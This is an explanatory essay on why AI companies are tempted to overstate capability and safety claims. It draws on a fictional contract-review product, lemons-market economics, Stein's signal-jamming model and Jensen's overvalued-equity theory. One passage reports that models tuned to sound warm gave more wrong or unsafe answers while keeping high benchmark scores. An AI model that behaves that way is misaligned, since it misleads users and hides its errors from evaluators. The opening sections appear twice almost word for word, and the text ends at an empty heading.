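# Market pressure and overstated claims about AI capability and safety

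## What an overstated claim is and why outsiders struggle to check it

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence make two broad kinds of claim about it. A capability claim describes what a product or model can do, such as transcribe speech in forty languages or write working software. A safety claim describes how unlikely it is to cause harm, or what the company has done to prevent harm. Either is overstated when it goes further than the facts support, and companies have commercial reasons to overstate both. Investors fund firms that seem to be ahead, customers buy from them, and rivals make bold claims of their own. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied how strong those reasons are, how often companies act on them, and how well courts and outside testers detect overstated claims.

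One kind of overstated claim is popularly called AI washing, which means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. The research firm Gartner (2017) used the term in a July press release, on the model of "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. Gartner counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or said their products used AI, and complained that many applied the label too freely. Some later accounts credit the AI Now Institute at New York University with first defining the term in 2019, but Gartner used it two years earlier and may not have been the first.

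The term "AI washing" has since broadened. In 2026 journalists also used it for bosses who blame layoffs on AI when the job cuts have other causes. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) includes "trustwashing", such as publishing an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Trustwashing concerns safety claims and is better kept apart from AI washing proper, because outsiders can test a capability claim far more easily than a safety claim.

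### Six ways to leave a false impression

Larkfield is a fictional company that sells Docket, an AI program that reads commercial contracts and flags risky clauses. The first five sentences below come from Larkfield's website. The last describes something the website leaves out, because an omission can't be quoted.

1. "Docket reviews every contract with no human involvement."
2. "Docket caught 96 percent of risky clauses in our tests."
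3. "Docket is the sharpest legal mind in the building."
4. "By next summer Docket will handle contracts in twelve languages."
5. "An outside laboratory will test every new version before we release it."
6. The website does not mention whether Docket ever shows one customer's contracts to another.

The line about human involvement is a **misstatement**, a statement of fact that is false when made, because Larkfield pays contractors to check a third of the documents. It would be a misstatement even if Larkfield's managers had never heard about the contractors. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices advertising, counts implied statements as well as express ones in its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), so a video of Docket at work in an empty office could mislead in the same way.

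The 96 percent is accurate, but Larkfield tested Docket only on short leases. On long supply contracts, Docket catches 60 percent. That makes the sentence a **half-truth**, literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from **pure omissions**, where a speaker says nothing about a matter and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Larkfield's silence about privacy on its website is a pure omission, even though its engineers once saw Docket mix up two customers' files. If the website had said "your contracts stay private", leaving out that incident would have made the statement a half-truth.

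**Puffery** is praise too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact. The claim that Docket is the sharpest mind in the building is an example, because no test could disprove it. The boundary of the category is unclear. The FTC refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery in a television antenna advertisement because the grossly exaggerated claims around it gave buyers a reason to take the phrase seriously. In *On Puffery* (2019), the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that courts assume, without evidence, that consumers do not rely on puffery.

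The remaining two concern the future. Larkfield's managers believe they will reach twelve languages. Four already work and the engineers are hopeful, but by summer they have reached only six. This is **sincere over-optimism**, an honest forecast that turns out too rosy. If the managers had already learned from an internal memo that twelve was impossible, the sentence would instead misreport what they believed. The line about the laboratory is a **broken promise**. Larkfield meant it, paid for two rounds of testing, and skipped the third when a rival launched early. Such promises matter a good deal in AI because much safety practice is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

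The law punishes some of these six and not others, but a reader of the website can't tell which kind they are reading. "96 percent" looks the same whether the tests were broad or narrow, and a forecast reads the same whether it was hopeful or cynical. Only people inside Larkfield have the facts needed to tell them apart.

### What the company knows and outsiders do not

Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. The standard account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners who value their cars at *p* or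 less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. That car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p* for it. The same holds at every price, so no cars sell.

Real markets seldom collapse so completely, and Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, not because they are realistic. But his conclusion about dishonesty applies to AI. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones cheat their customers and also drive out honest sellers, because buyers can no longer tell true claims from false ones. A contract-reading program that really catches 80 percent of risky clauses struggles to compete with Docket's claimed 96 percent.

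Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with AI systems. Participants completed three tasks of ten rounds each, and in each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. With no information about quality, people used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy, one of two components of its quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. When participants saw both components in a market full of lemons, they avoided the bad systems but still handed over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. Because the experimenters wrote the labels, rather than sellers with something to gain, the study measures the harm from missing information but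 not from inflated information, which could well be worse.

AI companies know much more about their models than outsiders do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they leave much of this unpublished. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any available to the public. A skeptical scientist can't rebuild a leading model to check a company's claims, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry that affect people seeking evidence in a dispute. They include access to the model itself, internal documents that record design decisions, the computing power to run an analysis, and logs of what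 the system did after release. These logs are the main evidence of how a system behaves in practice, and a company can publish a long technical report without releasing any of them.

Companies may withhold information for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers may publish less about their systems and the risks because criminals and hostile states could use the details to break the safeguards. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that keeps quiet for this reason from one that is hiding a failed test.

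### What a buyer can check, and when

The asymmetry matters more for some qualities than for others. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying (the fit of a coat), from experience qualities, which the buyer can judge only through use (the taste of a restaurant meal). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. In the usual example, a repaired car runs again, but the driver cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

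Sellers do seem to take advantage of customers who know less than they do. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was about a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in ways besides being harder to fool, so the figure is only suggestive. By contrast, the FTC reasons that sellers have little incentive to misrepresent a cheap, frequently bought product that customers can easily evaluate, because they want repeat business.

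Most capability claims, though not all, fall under search or experience. A law firm can run Docket on fifty old contracts whose problems it already knows. If that trial is too short to reveal a weakness, six months of use probably will.

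## What an overstated claim is and why outsiders struggle to check it

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence make claims about its capability and its safety. A capability claim describes what a product or model can do, such as transcribe speech in forty languages or write working software. A safety claim describes how unlikely it is to cause harm, or what the company has done to prevent harm. Either can go further than the facts allow, and companies have commercial reasons to overstate both. Investors fund firms that seem to be ahead, customers buy from them, and rivals make bold claims of their own. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied how strong these incentives are, how often they lead companies to overstate claims, and how well courts and outside testers detect it.

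One kind of overstated claim is popularly called AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. The research firm Gartner (2017) used the term in a July press release, by analogy with "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. Gartner counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI in their products, and complained that many technology vendors applied the AI label too freely. Some later accounts credit the AI Now Institute at New York University with first defining the term in 2019, but Gartner used it two years earlier, and others may have used it before Gartner.

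In 2026 journalists also used "AI washing" for bosses who blame layoffs on AI when the job cuts have other causes. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) includes "trustwashing" in the term, such as publishing an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. It is better to keep trustwashing separate from AI washing because it concerns safety claims, which are far harder for outsiders to test than capability claims.

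### Six ways to leave a false impression

Suppose a fictional company called Larkfield sells Docket, an AI program that reads commercial contracts and flags risky clauses. The first five sentences below come from Larkfield's website. The last describes something the website leaves out, so it can't be a quotation.

1. "Docket reviews every contract with no human involvement."
2. "Docket caught 96 percent of risky clauses in our tests."
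3. "Docket is the sharpest legal mind in the building."
4. "By next summer Docket will handle contracts in twelve languages."
5. "An outside laboratory will test every new version before we release it."
6. Nowhere does Larkfield address whether Docket ever shows one customer's contracts to another.

The line about human involvement is a misstatement, a statement of fact that is false when made, because Larkfield pays contractors to check a third of the documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, counts implied statements as well as express ones (FTC, 1983), so a video of Docket at work in an empty office could mislead in the same way. A misstatement doesn't have to be deliberate, so the line would be one even if Larkfield's managers had never heard about the contractors.

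The 96 percent figure is accurate, but Larkfield tested Docket only on short leases, and on long supply contracts it catches 60 percent. The sentence is therefore a half-truth, literally true but misleading because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing on a matter and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Larkfield's engineers once saw Docket mix up two customers' files, and the company has published nothing on the subject. If it had written "your contracts stay private" without mentioning the incident, that statement would have been a half-truth.

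Puffery is praise too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact. The claim that Docket is "the sharpest mind in the building" is an example, because no test could disprove it. The line between puffery and factual claims is not always clear. The FTC refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery in the marketing of a television antenna, because the grossly exaggerated claims around the phrase gave buyers a reason to take it seriously. In *On Puffery* (2019), the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that courts assume, without evidence, that consumers do not rely on puffery.

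The forecast about languages and the promise about testing concern the future. Larkfield's managers believe they will reach twelve languages. They have four working and the engineers are hopeful, but by summer they reach only six. This is sincere over-optimism. If an internal memo had already convinced the managers that twelve was impossible, they would instead be misreporting what they believed.

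The line about the laboratory is a broken promise. Larkfield meant to keep it and paid for two rounds of testing, but skipped the third when a rival launched early. Promises like this matter a good deal in AI, where much safety practice is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, cites a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were kept unevenly.

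Some of these six sentences are punishable by law and others are not, but a reader of the website can't tell which kind each one is. "96 percent" looks the same whether the tests were broad or narrow, and a hopeful forecast reads the same as a cynical one. Only people inside Larkfield have the facts needed to tell them apart.

### What the company knows and outsiders do not

Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners who value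 their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. That car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p* for it. The same is true at every price, so no cars sell.

Real markets seldom collapse so completely, and Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, not for realism. His conclusion about dishonesty is the part that applies to AI. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones cheat their own customers, and they also drive out honest sellers, because buyers can no longer tell true claims from false ones. A contract-reading program that really does catch 80 percent of risky clauses struggles to compete with Docket's claim of 96 percent.

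Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with AI systems. In each of several rounds, participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". With no information about quality, people used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy, one of two components of its quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

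In a market full of lemons, participants who saw both components avoided the bad systems but still handed over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. The experimenters wrote the labels and had nothing to sell, so the study measures the harm from missing information rather than from inflated information, which could well be worse.

AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems they encountered and how their models did on internal tests, but they leave much of this unpublished. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything the public can use. A skeptical scientist can't simply rebuild a model to check a claim, because training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

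*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry that affect people seeking evidence in a dispute. They include access to the model, internal documents that record design decisions, and logs of what the system did after release. The logs are the main evidence of how a system behaves in practice, but a company can publish a long technical report without releasing any of them.

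A company may withhold information to protect trade secrets rather than to hide something bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers may publish less about their systems and the risks because criminals and state actors could use the details to break the safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell a company that keeps quiet for this reason from one that is hiding a failed test.

### What a buyer can check, and when

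How much the asymmetry matters depends on the quality being judged. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying (the fit of a coat), from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use (the taste of a restaurant meal). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. The usual example is car repair, where the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

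Sellers seem to take advantage of customers who can't easily evaluate what they are buying. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was about a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The figure is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other people in ways besides being harder to fool. By contrast, the FTC reasons that sellers have little incentive to misrepresent a cheap, frequently bought product that customers can easily evaluate, because they want those customers to come back.

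Most capability claims concern search or experience qualities. A law firm can run Docket on fifty old contracts whose problems it already knows, and if the trial is too short to reveal a weakness, six months of use probably will. These categories don't fit every case exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests, stayed close to those of more reliable models. A buyer who read only the scores would have missed the higher error rate, but could still have discovered it by using the models and checking their answers.

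Protection against rare harm is a credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't readily judge even after using the product. Suppose Docket leaks a file once in every million documents. A firm that runs 10,000 documents through it has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no leaks. If a rival program leaked ten times as often, about nine in ten such firms would still see none. The leaked file may also be another company's contract, and that company may never learn where it went.

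People worry that the most capable general-purpose models could, among other harms, help someone build weapons. Those harms would fall on strangers and might happen only once. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares the buyer to someone trying to judge the safety of aviation software, and notes that waiting for failures is a poor way to learn if a failure could be irreversible. The company may not know whether its model is safe either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

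Some safety claims are easier to check. Anyone can type a plainly dangerous request and see whether the model refuses. Labels can also help. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) notes that disclosure can turn a credence quality into one that buyers check before purchase, as a list of ingredients does for someone with an allergy. But buyers who rely on a label still have to trust whoever wrote it.

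### Who relies on these claims

Investors decide whether to invest and at what price. In Axios's *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019), the analyst Brandon Purcell said that heads of technology start-ups are tempted to AI-wash because they know it will bring funding. Customers decide whether to buy a product and how closely to monitor it; a law firm that believes the 96 percent figure may stop reading its own contracts. Staff choose where to work partly based on what an employer tells them about its prospects, and some hold shares whose value depends on the same claims. Staff who worry about the dangers of AI may care as much about an employer's safety claims as about pay.

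Regulators must decide which products to examine and whether new rules are necessary, and the developer's own test results are often the best evidence they have. Members of the public may never buy the product or own shares in the company, but they decide which laws to support and would suffer some of the harm. A company might want investors to think its new model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless, but both will read the same announcement.

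An incentive to overstate does not show that a particular company has done so, because nearly every firm in the industry has the same incentive, including scrupulous ones. A company can also publish a wrong figure because it believed the results of a badly designed test. To show that Larkfield misled anyone about Docket's accuracy, someone would have to compare the 96 percent figure with the test records Larkfield held when it published the figure.

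## How the share price gives managers a reason to overstate

Larkfield's incentives cannot prove that it misled anyone, but economists know a good deal about how strong such incentives are and where they come from. Most of their research concerns the profits of ordinary listed companies, not AI. It starts with managers who care about the current share price because they own shares, are paid in them, or will soon need to sell new ones to raise money.

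In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) argued that managers will inflate their results even when investors see through it, and that they will do so more if they care more about the share price. He was replying to a view once held by many economists, that managers gain nothing by inflating results because investors expect it and mark the results down. The finance scholar Michael Jensen took this view in 1986, and blamed short-sighted management on executives who held too little stock or misunderstood how investors value companies.

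### Why managers inflate results when nobody is fooled

In Stein's model, a company's yearly earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Neither managers nor investors can see the two separately. Investors forecast future earnings from a weighted average of past ones. A good year raises that forecast, and with it the share price, because some of the improvement will probably last.

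Managers can raise this year's earnings by reducing next year's, for example by skimping on client care or charging prices that drive customers away later. Each extra dollar now reduces next year's earnings by more than a dollar plus interest, and the loss per dollar grows as managers take more. Outsiders can't see this happening because spending on clients looks like any other running cost. They would notice a cancelled factory, so managers gain less by cancelling one.

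Suppose managers will sell a fraction *π* of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. They go on taking from next year until the last extra dollar of earnings this year costs them, in next year's earnings,

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πa*/*r*)

where *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *a* is the weight investors give to the latest year when they forecast. If managers sell nothing, the formula comes to 1 + *r*, and they have no reason to inflate. Now let *r* be 10 percent and *a* one half, and let managers sell a tenth of their shares. The formula gives 1.83, so managers will give up as much as $1.83 next year to report one more dollar today, although a dollar today is worth only $1.10 next year. The share price tempts them this strongly because investors raise their forecasts for every later year as well. With these numbers, each extra dollar of reported earnings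 adds $5 to the value of the company's shares.

A one-period simplification, which is not Stein's own, makes the trap easier to see. Larkfield's true result is *v*, and it reports *v* + *b*, where *b* is inflation. Investors subtract the inflation they expect, and the share price moves by *k* for each unit Larkfield reports. Its managers put a weight *w* on the price. Inflation reduces their payoff by *b*²/2, through lost business later or the risk of getting caught, so the loss grows faster than the exaggeration. Their net gain from inflating is *wkb* − *b*²/2, which is largest when *b* = *wk*. The amount investors subtract does not affect this choice, because they will subtract it from an honest report too.

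With *w* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, managers inflate the report by 0.3. Investors who know this subtract 0.3 from the report and price the shares correctly. If Larkfield reports honestly, investors still subtract 0.3, and the shares sell for 0.15 less than they should. The table gives the managers' payoff in each case, compared with when managers are honest and investors know it.

| | Larkfield is honest | Larkfield inflates by 0.3 |
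|---|---|---|
| Investors expect honesty | 0 | +0.045 |
| Investors expect inflation of 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.045 |

Managers do better by 0.045 if they inflate, whatever investors expect. Investors can work this out, so they expect managers to inflate, and the managers end up at −0.045 because they pay for an exaggeration that fools nobody. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Economists use the term signal-jamming for inflating a result that others use to judge you, even though they expect the inflation.

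Investors avoid being fooled here only because they know *w* and *k*. Suppose Larkfield's managers are about to sell most of their shares, so that *w* is really 0.9. They inflate by 0.45, investors still subtract 0.3, and the shares are overpriced by 0.075. Outsiders seldom know how badly a company's managers need a good price this quarter, so real investors probably make more mistakes than the investors in Stein's model.

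In Stein's account, managers never state anything false. The extra earnings are real, and the harm comes from what managers gave up to get them. An AI company would be doing the same if it released a model before it was ready, or tuned the model to a benchmark in ways that made it worse for ordinary use. Inventing a benchmark score would be a misstatement, with different legal consequences, but both raise the share price until someone finds out.

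The argument applies to any result that moves the price. It fits capability claims well because investors connect capability with future sales. Whether it fits safety claims depends largely on whether investors will pay more for a safer company. If they won't, *k* is close to zero and the share price gives managers little reason to exaggerate, though regulators and customers may still give them one.

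### What finance chiefs say they would do

Managers deliberately hide much of what Stein describes, so researchers have tried asking them about it. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* reports a 2004 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, who asked 401 chief financial officers what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 percent said it might cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than 55 percent said it might delay a new project, even if that sacrificed a little value. Almost 40 percent said it might book revenue this quarter instead of next, where the rules allowed either, or offer customers incentives to buy sooner.

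The question was hypothetical, and "might" is a weak word. Every option on the list was legal, so the survey supports Stein's account of managers who sacrifice future earnings but is weak evidence of how many would lie. Still, the respondents run their companies' finances and had no obvious reason to make themselves look worse than they are.

Companies have a good reason to care about targets. Jensen cites figures showing that when a company beats analysts' forecasts, its shares outperform those of similarly sized companies by an average of 5.5 percent over the quarter, and when it misses, they underperform by about 5 percent. Some of that difference must reflect real news about the business, so a company could gain less than this by only inflating its results.

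Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022) argue in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* that a company that cuts research to hit a target may even be conveying something true. Suppose a company's share price has fallen, and its managers know that the cause is temporary. They can't prove it, and any manager in trouble would say the same, but they can cut research and report higher earnings. A company whose prospects really have worsened would find this too costly to copy, so the higher figure gives investors some evidence that the managers are right.

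In a version of the paper dated June 2026, the three economists tested the idea on a 2003 scandal in which US regulators investigated several families of mutual funds for illegal trading. Investors pulled their money out, which put selling pressure on the shares those funds held, including shares in companies with no part in the scandal. Companies more exposed to these funds were more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research. An increase of one standard deviation in the funds' ownership raised the likelihood by 16.4 percentage points; the average likelihood across the sample was 11.2 percent. Heavily exposed companies that did this also got a better reaction from investors when they announced earnings, and their shares did better over the next three years than those of matched companies.

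This is good evidence that Stein's account does not explain every cut. Aghamolla and colleagues also point out that there is little large-scale evidence that short-termism causes big long-run losses, so the behavior Stein describes may be common without doing much damage. They do not deny that it happens, and in their data short-term pressure made cuts more likely. Even an informative cut gives up a worthwhile investment.

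Their argument gives little reassurance about false claims, though. Cutting research works as a signal because a weak company can't afford to make the same cuts as a strong one, but it can publish "96 percent" just as easily, at least until someone checks.

### When the price is higher than the company can justify

In Stein's model, investors price shares correctly on average. Jensen later became more worried about what happens when investors misprice them. In 1986 he had expected the stock market to discipline managers, but after Enron and other large American companies collapsed in the early 2000s, he argued that a high enough share price could corrupt managers.

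He called the problem overvalued equity, meaning shares priced so high that the company could justify the price only by luck. He had in mind errors of 100 or 1,000 percent, because managers can tolerate small ones. By this definition, managers of an overvalued company cannot expect to justify its share price through honest work, so honest work will sooner or later fail to satisfy investors.

An invented example shows how quickly the gap between expected and actual sales can grow. Larkfield has yearly sales of $100 million. Its share price is based on sales growing by 30 percent a year, but they are growing by 15 percent. At first its managers give optimistic guidance, the company's public forecast of its results. By the end of the first year they need sales of $130 million and have $115 million, so they persuade customers to sign $15 million of next year's contracts early. In the second year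 investors expect $169 million. Larkfield would have sold about $132 million, but it has already counted $15 million of that. It is now about $52 million short, more than three times the first year's gap, and its managers no longer have an easy way to make up the difference.

According to Jensen, managers in this position first use up the projects that create value, then turn to ones that only seem to. They buy other companies with their overpriced shares, which makes the business appear to grow, and they spend cheap capital on risky ventures that appeal to investors. Eventually they manipulate the accounts, and some commit fraud. Jensen thought fear of the crash, more than greed, drove otherwise honest managers to the last step.

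Managers could instead tell investors that the share price is too high. Warren Buffett has done this at Berkshire Hathaway, but few have followed him. Jensen imagined how a board would answer a chief executive who proposed it: "If you can't do it, we will get someone who can." A high price also feels like success. It brings admiring press coverage, makes the executives' stock options more valuable and lets the company raise money easily. If rivals are also overvalued and hiding it, they will appear to be meeting the same targets, and the board will conclude that its own managers are at fault.

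Outsiders cannot easily correct an inflated share price either. Someone can profit by buying a whole company when its shares are too cheap and running it better, but nobody profits by buying an overpriced company to bring its price down.

Even managers who recognize the danger may not avoid it. On the day the online toy shop eToys listed in May 1999, the stake held by its chief executive, Toby Lenk, reached $850 million. "This is bad," he told his finance chief. "We're going to live to regret this." He still built enough capacity for $500 million of sales. Sales peaked at $200 million, and eToys filed for bankruptcy protection 21 months after listing.

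Jensen's main example is the energy trader Enron. Its shares were worth $70 billion at their peak, but he guessed the business was worth about $30 billion. The other $40 billion was a mistake that investors would have corrected sooner or later. Enron's managers tried to defend the inflated price by hiding debt in partnerships and overhyping new ventures such as broadband. In doing so they ruined the company's reputation, which a trading business can't do without, and destroyed the $30 billion as well.

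The Canadian telecommunications company Nortel harmed its shareholders mainly through acquisitions. Between 1997 and 2001 it bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion, often paying in its own soaring shares, and later wrote off most of them. Jensen put the cost to shareholders at $44.5 billion. This was the difference between Nortel's value at the end of 2001, $24 billion, and the $68.5 billion it would have needed to give the shareholders of October 1997 a return of 12 percent a year.

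That method makes the figure look more reliable than it is. Roughly $18 billion of it is the fall below the 1997 share price, and the other $26 billion or so is the 12 percent return that shareholders did not get. Telecommunications shares crashed everywhere in those years, so even a cautiously run Nortel would probably not have earned that return. The company did waste a great deal of money, but Jensen's figure doesn't distinguish losses caused by overvaluation from losses caused by the industry's crash.

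Jensen also cites a wider study, by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), of companies that announced acquisitions. Between 1998 and 2001, the buyers' shares lost a total of $240 billion in the three days around their announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in the whole of the 1980s. The worst losses came from 87 deals, whose buyers had unusually high valuations and paid mostly in shares. This is consistent with the idea that overvalued companies buy growth to make their share price look justified. Jensen accepts that it is also consistent with a more favourable explanation, in which the same companies' earlier acquisitions had created real value.

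### Can anyone spot an overvalued company in time?

Jensen's theory is much easier to apply to a company after it has collapsed. His $30 billion valuation of Enron is a guess made with hindsight. Many companies have looked far too expensive and then grown enough to justify the price. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value when the dot-com boom ended, and anyone who called them overvalued in 1999 would have seemed right for several years, until the company became one of the largest in the world.

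Jensen gave two signs that a company is overvalued. The first is that its managers see they cannot meet the performance that would justify the share price. This depends on what managers privately believe, which outsiders can't observe, and it fails if managers are deluded. Jensen thought overvaluation would do its damage even then, since optimism does not help a company deliver results it can't achieve. The second sign is that managers commit fraud to support the price, in which case, he argued, they must have known it was too high. This sign comes too late to prevent anything, and it can't serve as evidence for the theory because it assumes that overvaluation is what leads to fraud.

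The theory is still useful because it predicts that managers are likely to start exaggerating if they learn that they can't meet expectations and are afraid to say so. An investigator with access to internal forecasts could check whether this condition held at a particular company. Outsiders can't use the theory to identify which AI companies are overvalued today, and a high valuation alone is poor evidence that a company's claims are false.

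Jensen suggested that boards talk regularly to short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall and so have a reason to look for weaknesses that everyone else would rather ignore. That advice is hard for a private company to follow, because outsiders have few ways to bet against its shares.

### Do stock options lead to misreporting?

If the share price tempts managers to misreport, those with more money at stake should do it more often. Stock options offer one way to test this. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, and it is "in the money" when the market price is above that. Jensen thought that paying the managers of an overvalued company in shares and options was like throwing gasoline on a fire.

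He cited a study by Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2004) of 100 companies that had restated their earnings, or corrected accounts they had already published. Their chief executives held in-the-money options worth $30.1 million on average. At 100 similar companies with no restatements, the average was $2.3 million.

The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that options cause misreporting. Exaggeration could just as easily have made the options valuable, because an inflated share price raises the value of options managers already hold. Jensen himself wanted to start with all companies and test whether those with more share-based pay later restate their accounts more often.

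Other researchers have found no link. *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared companies that US regulators had accused of accounting fraud with companies they had not accused, and found no consistent connection between the accusations and how much executives stood to gain from a higher share price. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) matched chief executives who worked in similar circumstances but had different amounts of equity. It found no sign that those with more equity had more accounting irregularities, and some evidence that they had fewer.

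These results do not necessarily contradict Stein's model. In it, shares that managers will sell soon cause the problem, while shares they must keep for years give them a reason to protect the company. A study that combines the two kinds of shares could easily find no effect. Jensen made a similar point when he recommended preventing managers from selling their shares quickly. Still, the evidence does not justify assuming that a chief executive with a large shareholding is more likely to mislead the public.

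### How the pressure reaches private AI companies

A private company has no daily share price and no quarterly earnings forecasts to beat. Stein also thought that young companies might feel less pressure to inflate their earnings. Investors in a biotechnology start-up know that its future depends on a drug it hasn't finished developing, so they learn little from this year's earnings. The same is true of an AI company that loses money while it builds its next model. Investors are likely to judge that company by its revenue growth, its number of users and what its latest model can do, so its managers are tempted to overstate those instead.

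Private companies also sell shares, and Stein's *π* can stand for the need to raise money as well as for managers' own sales. A company can ignore what investors think this year if it has plenty of cash, but not if it must soon sell new shares. Managers who know they will have to sell shares may behave differently long before the sale.

Leading AI companies need enormous sums. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that this money gave it flexibility over when to go public. She described going public as "another fundraise" and showed them slides of fast revenue growth. At the time, OpenAI's losses were widening, its rival Anthropic had overtaken it on quarterly revenue, and investors wanted a clearer view of its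 finances.

*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI was raising money again in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By December it had cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion. Investors had become more cautious after Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected. This shows that private investors can refuse a price and that a company in this position has a lot to gain from good news, though it doesn't suggest that OpenAI exaggerated anything.

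Staff share sales add a more personal motive. Private AI companies sometimes arrange for employees to sell shares to investors at an agreed price before a listing. CNBC reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The people who build and test a model may therefore gain directly if investors think highly of it at the time of the sale. This is very close to Stein's set-up, in which managers sell some of their shares now and keep the rest.

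A fund that invests billions of dollars in a private company can ask for internal figures that the public never sees. This should reduce the problem, since Stein noted that companies have less need to impress well-informed investors through the share price. However, investors choose how hard to look, and customers and the public don't see what they find.

A planned listing gives managers the incentives of a public company early, because they have reason to care now about the results and reputation that buyers will see when the shares go on sale. Early investors and staff also begin to count on a particular price. When reports in June 2026 suggested that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list, shares in SoftBank, one of its largest investors, fell by as much as 13 percent (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

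### OpenAI's postponed listing

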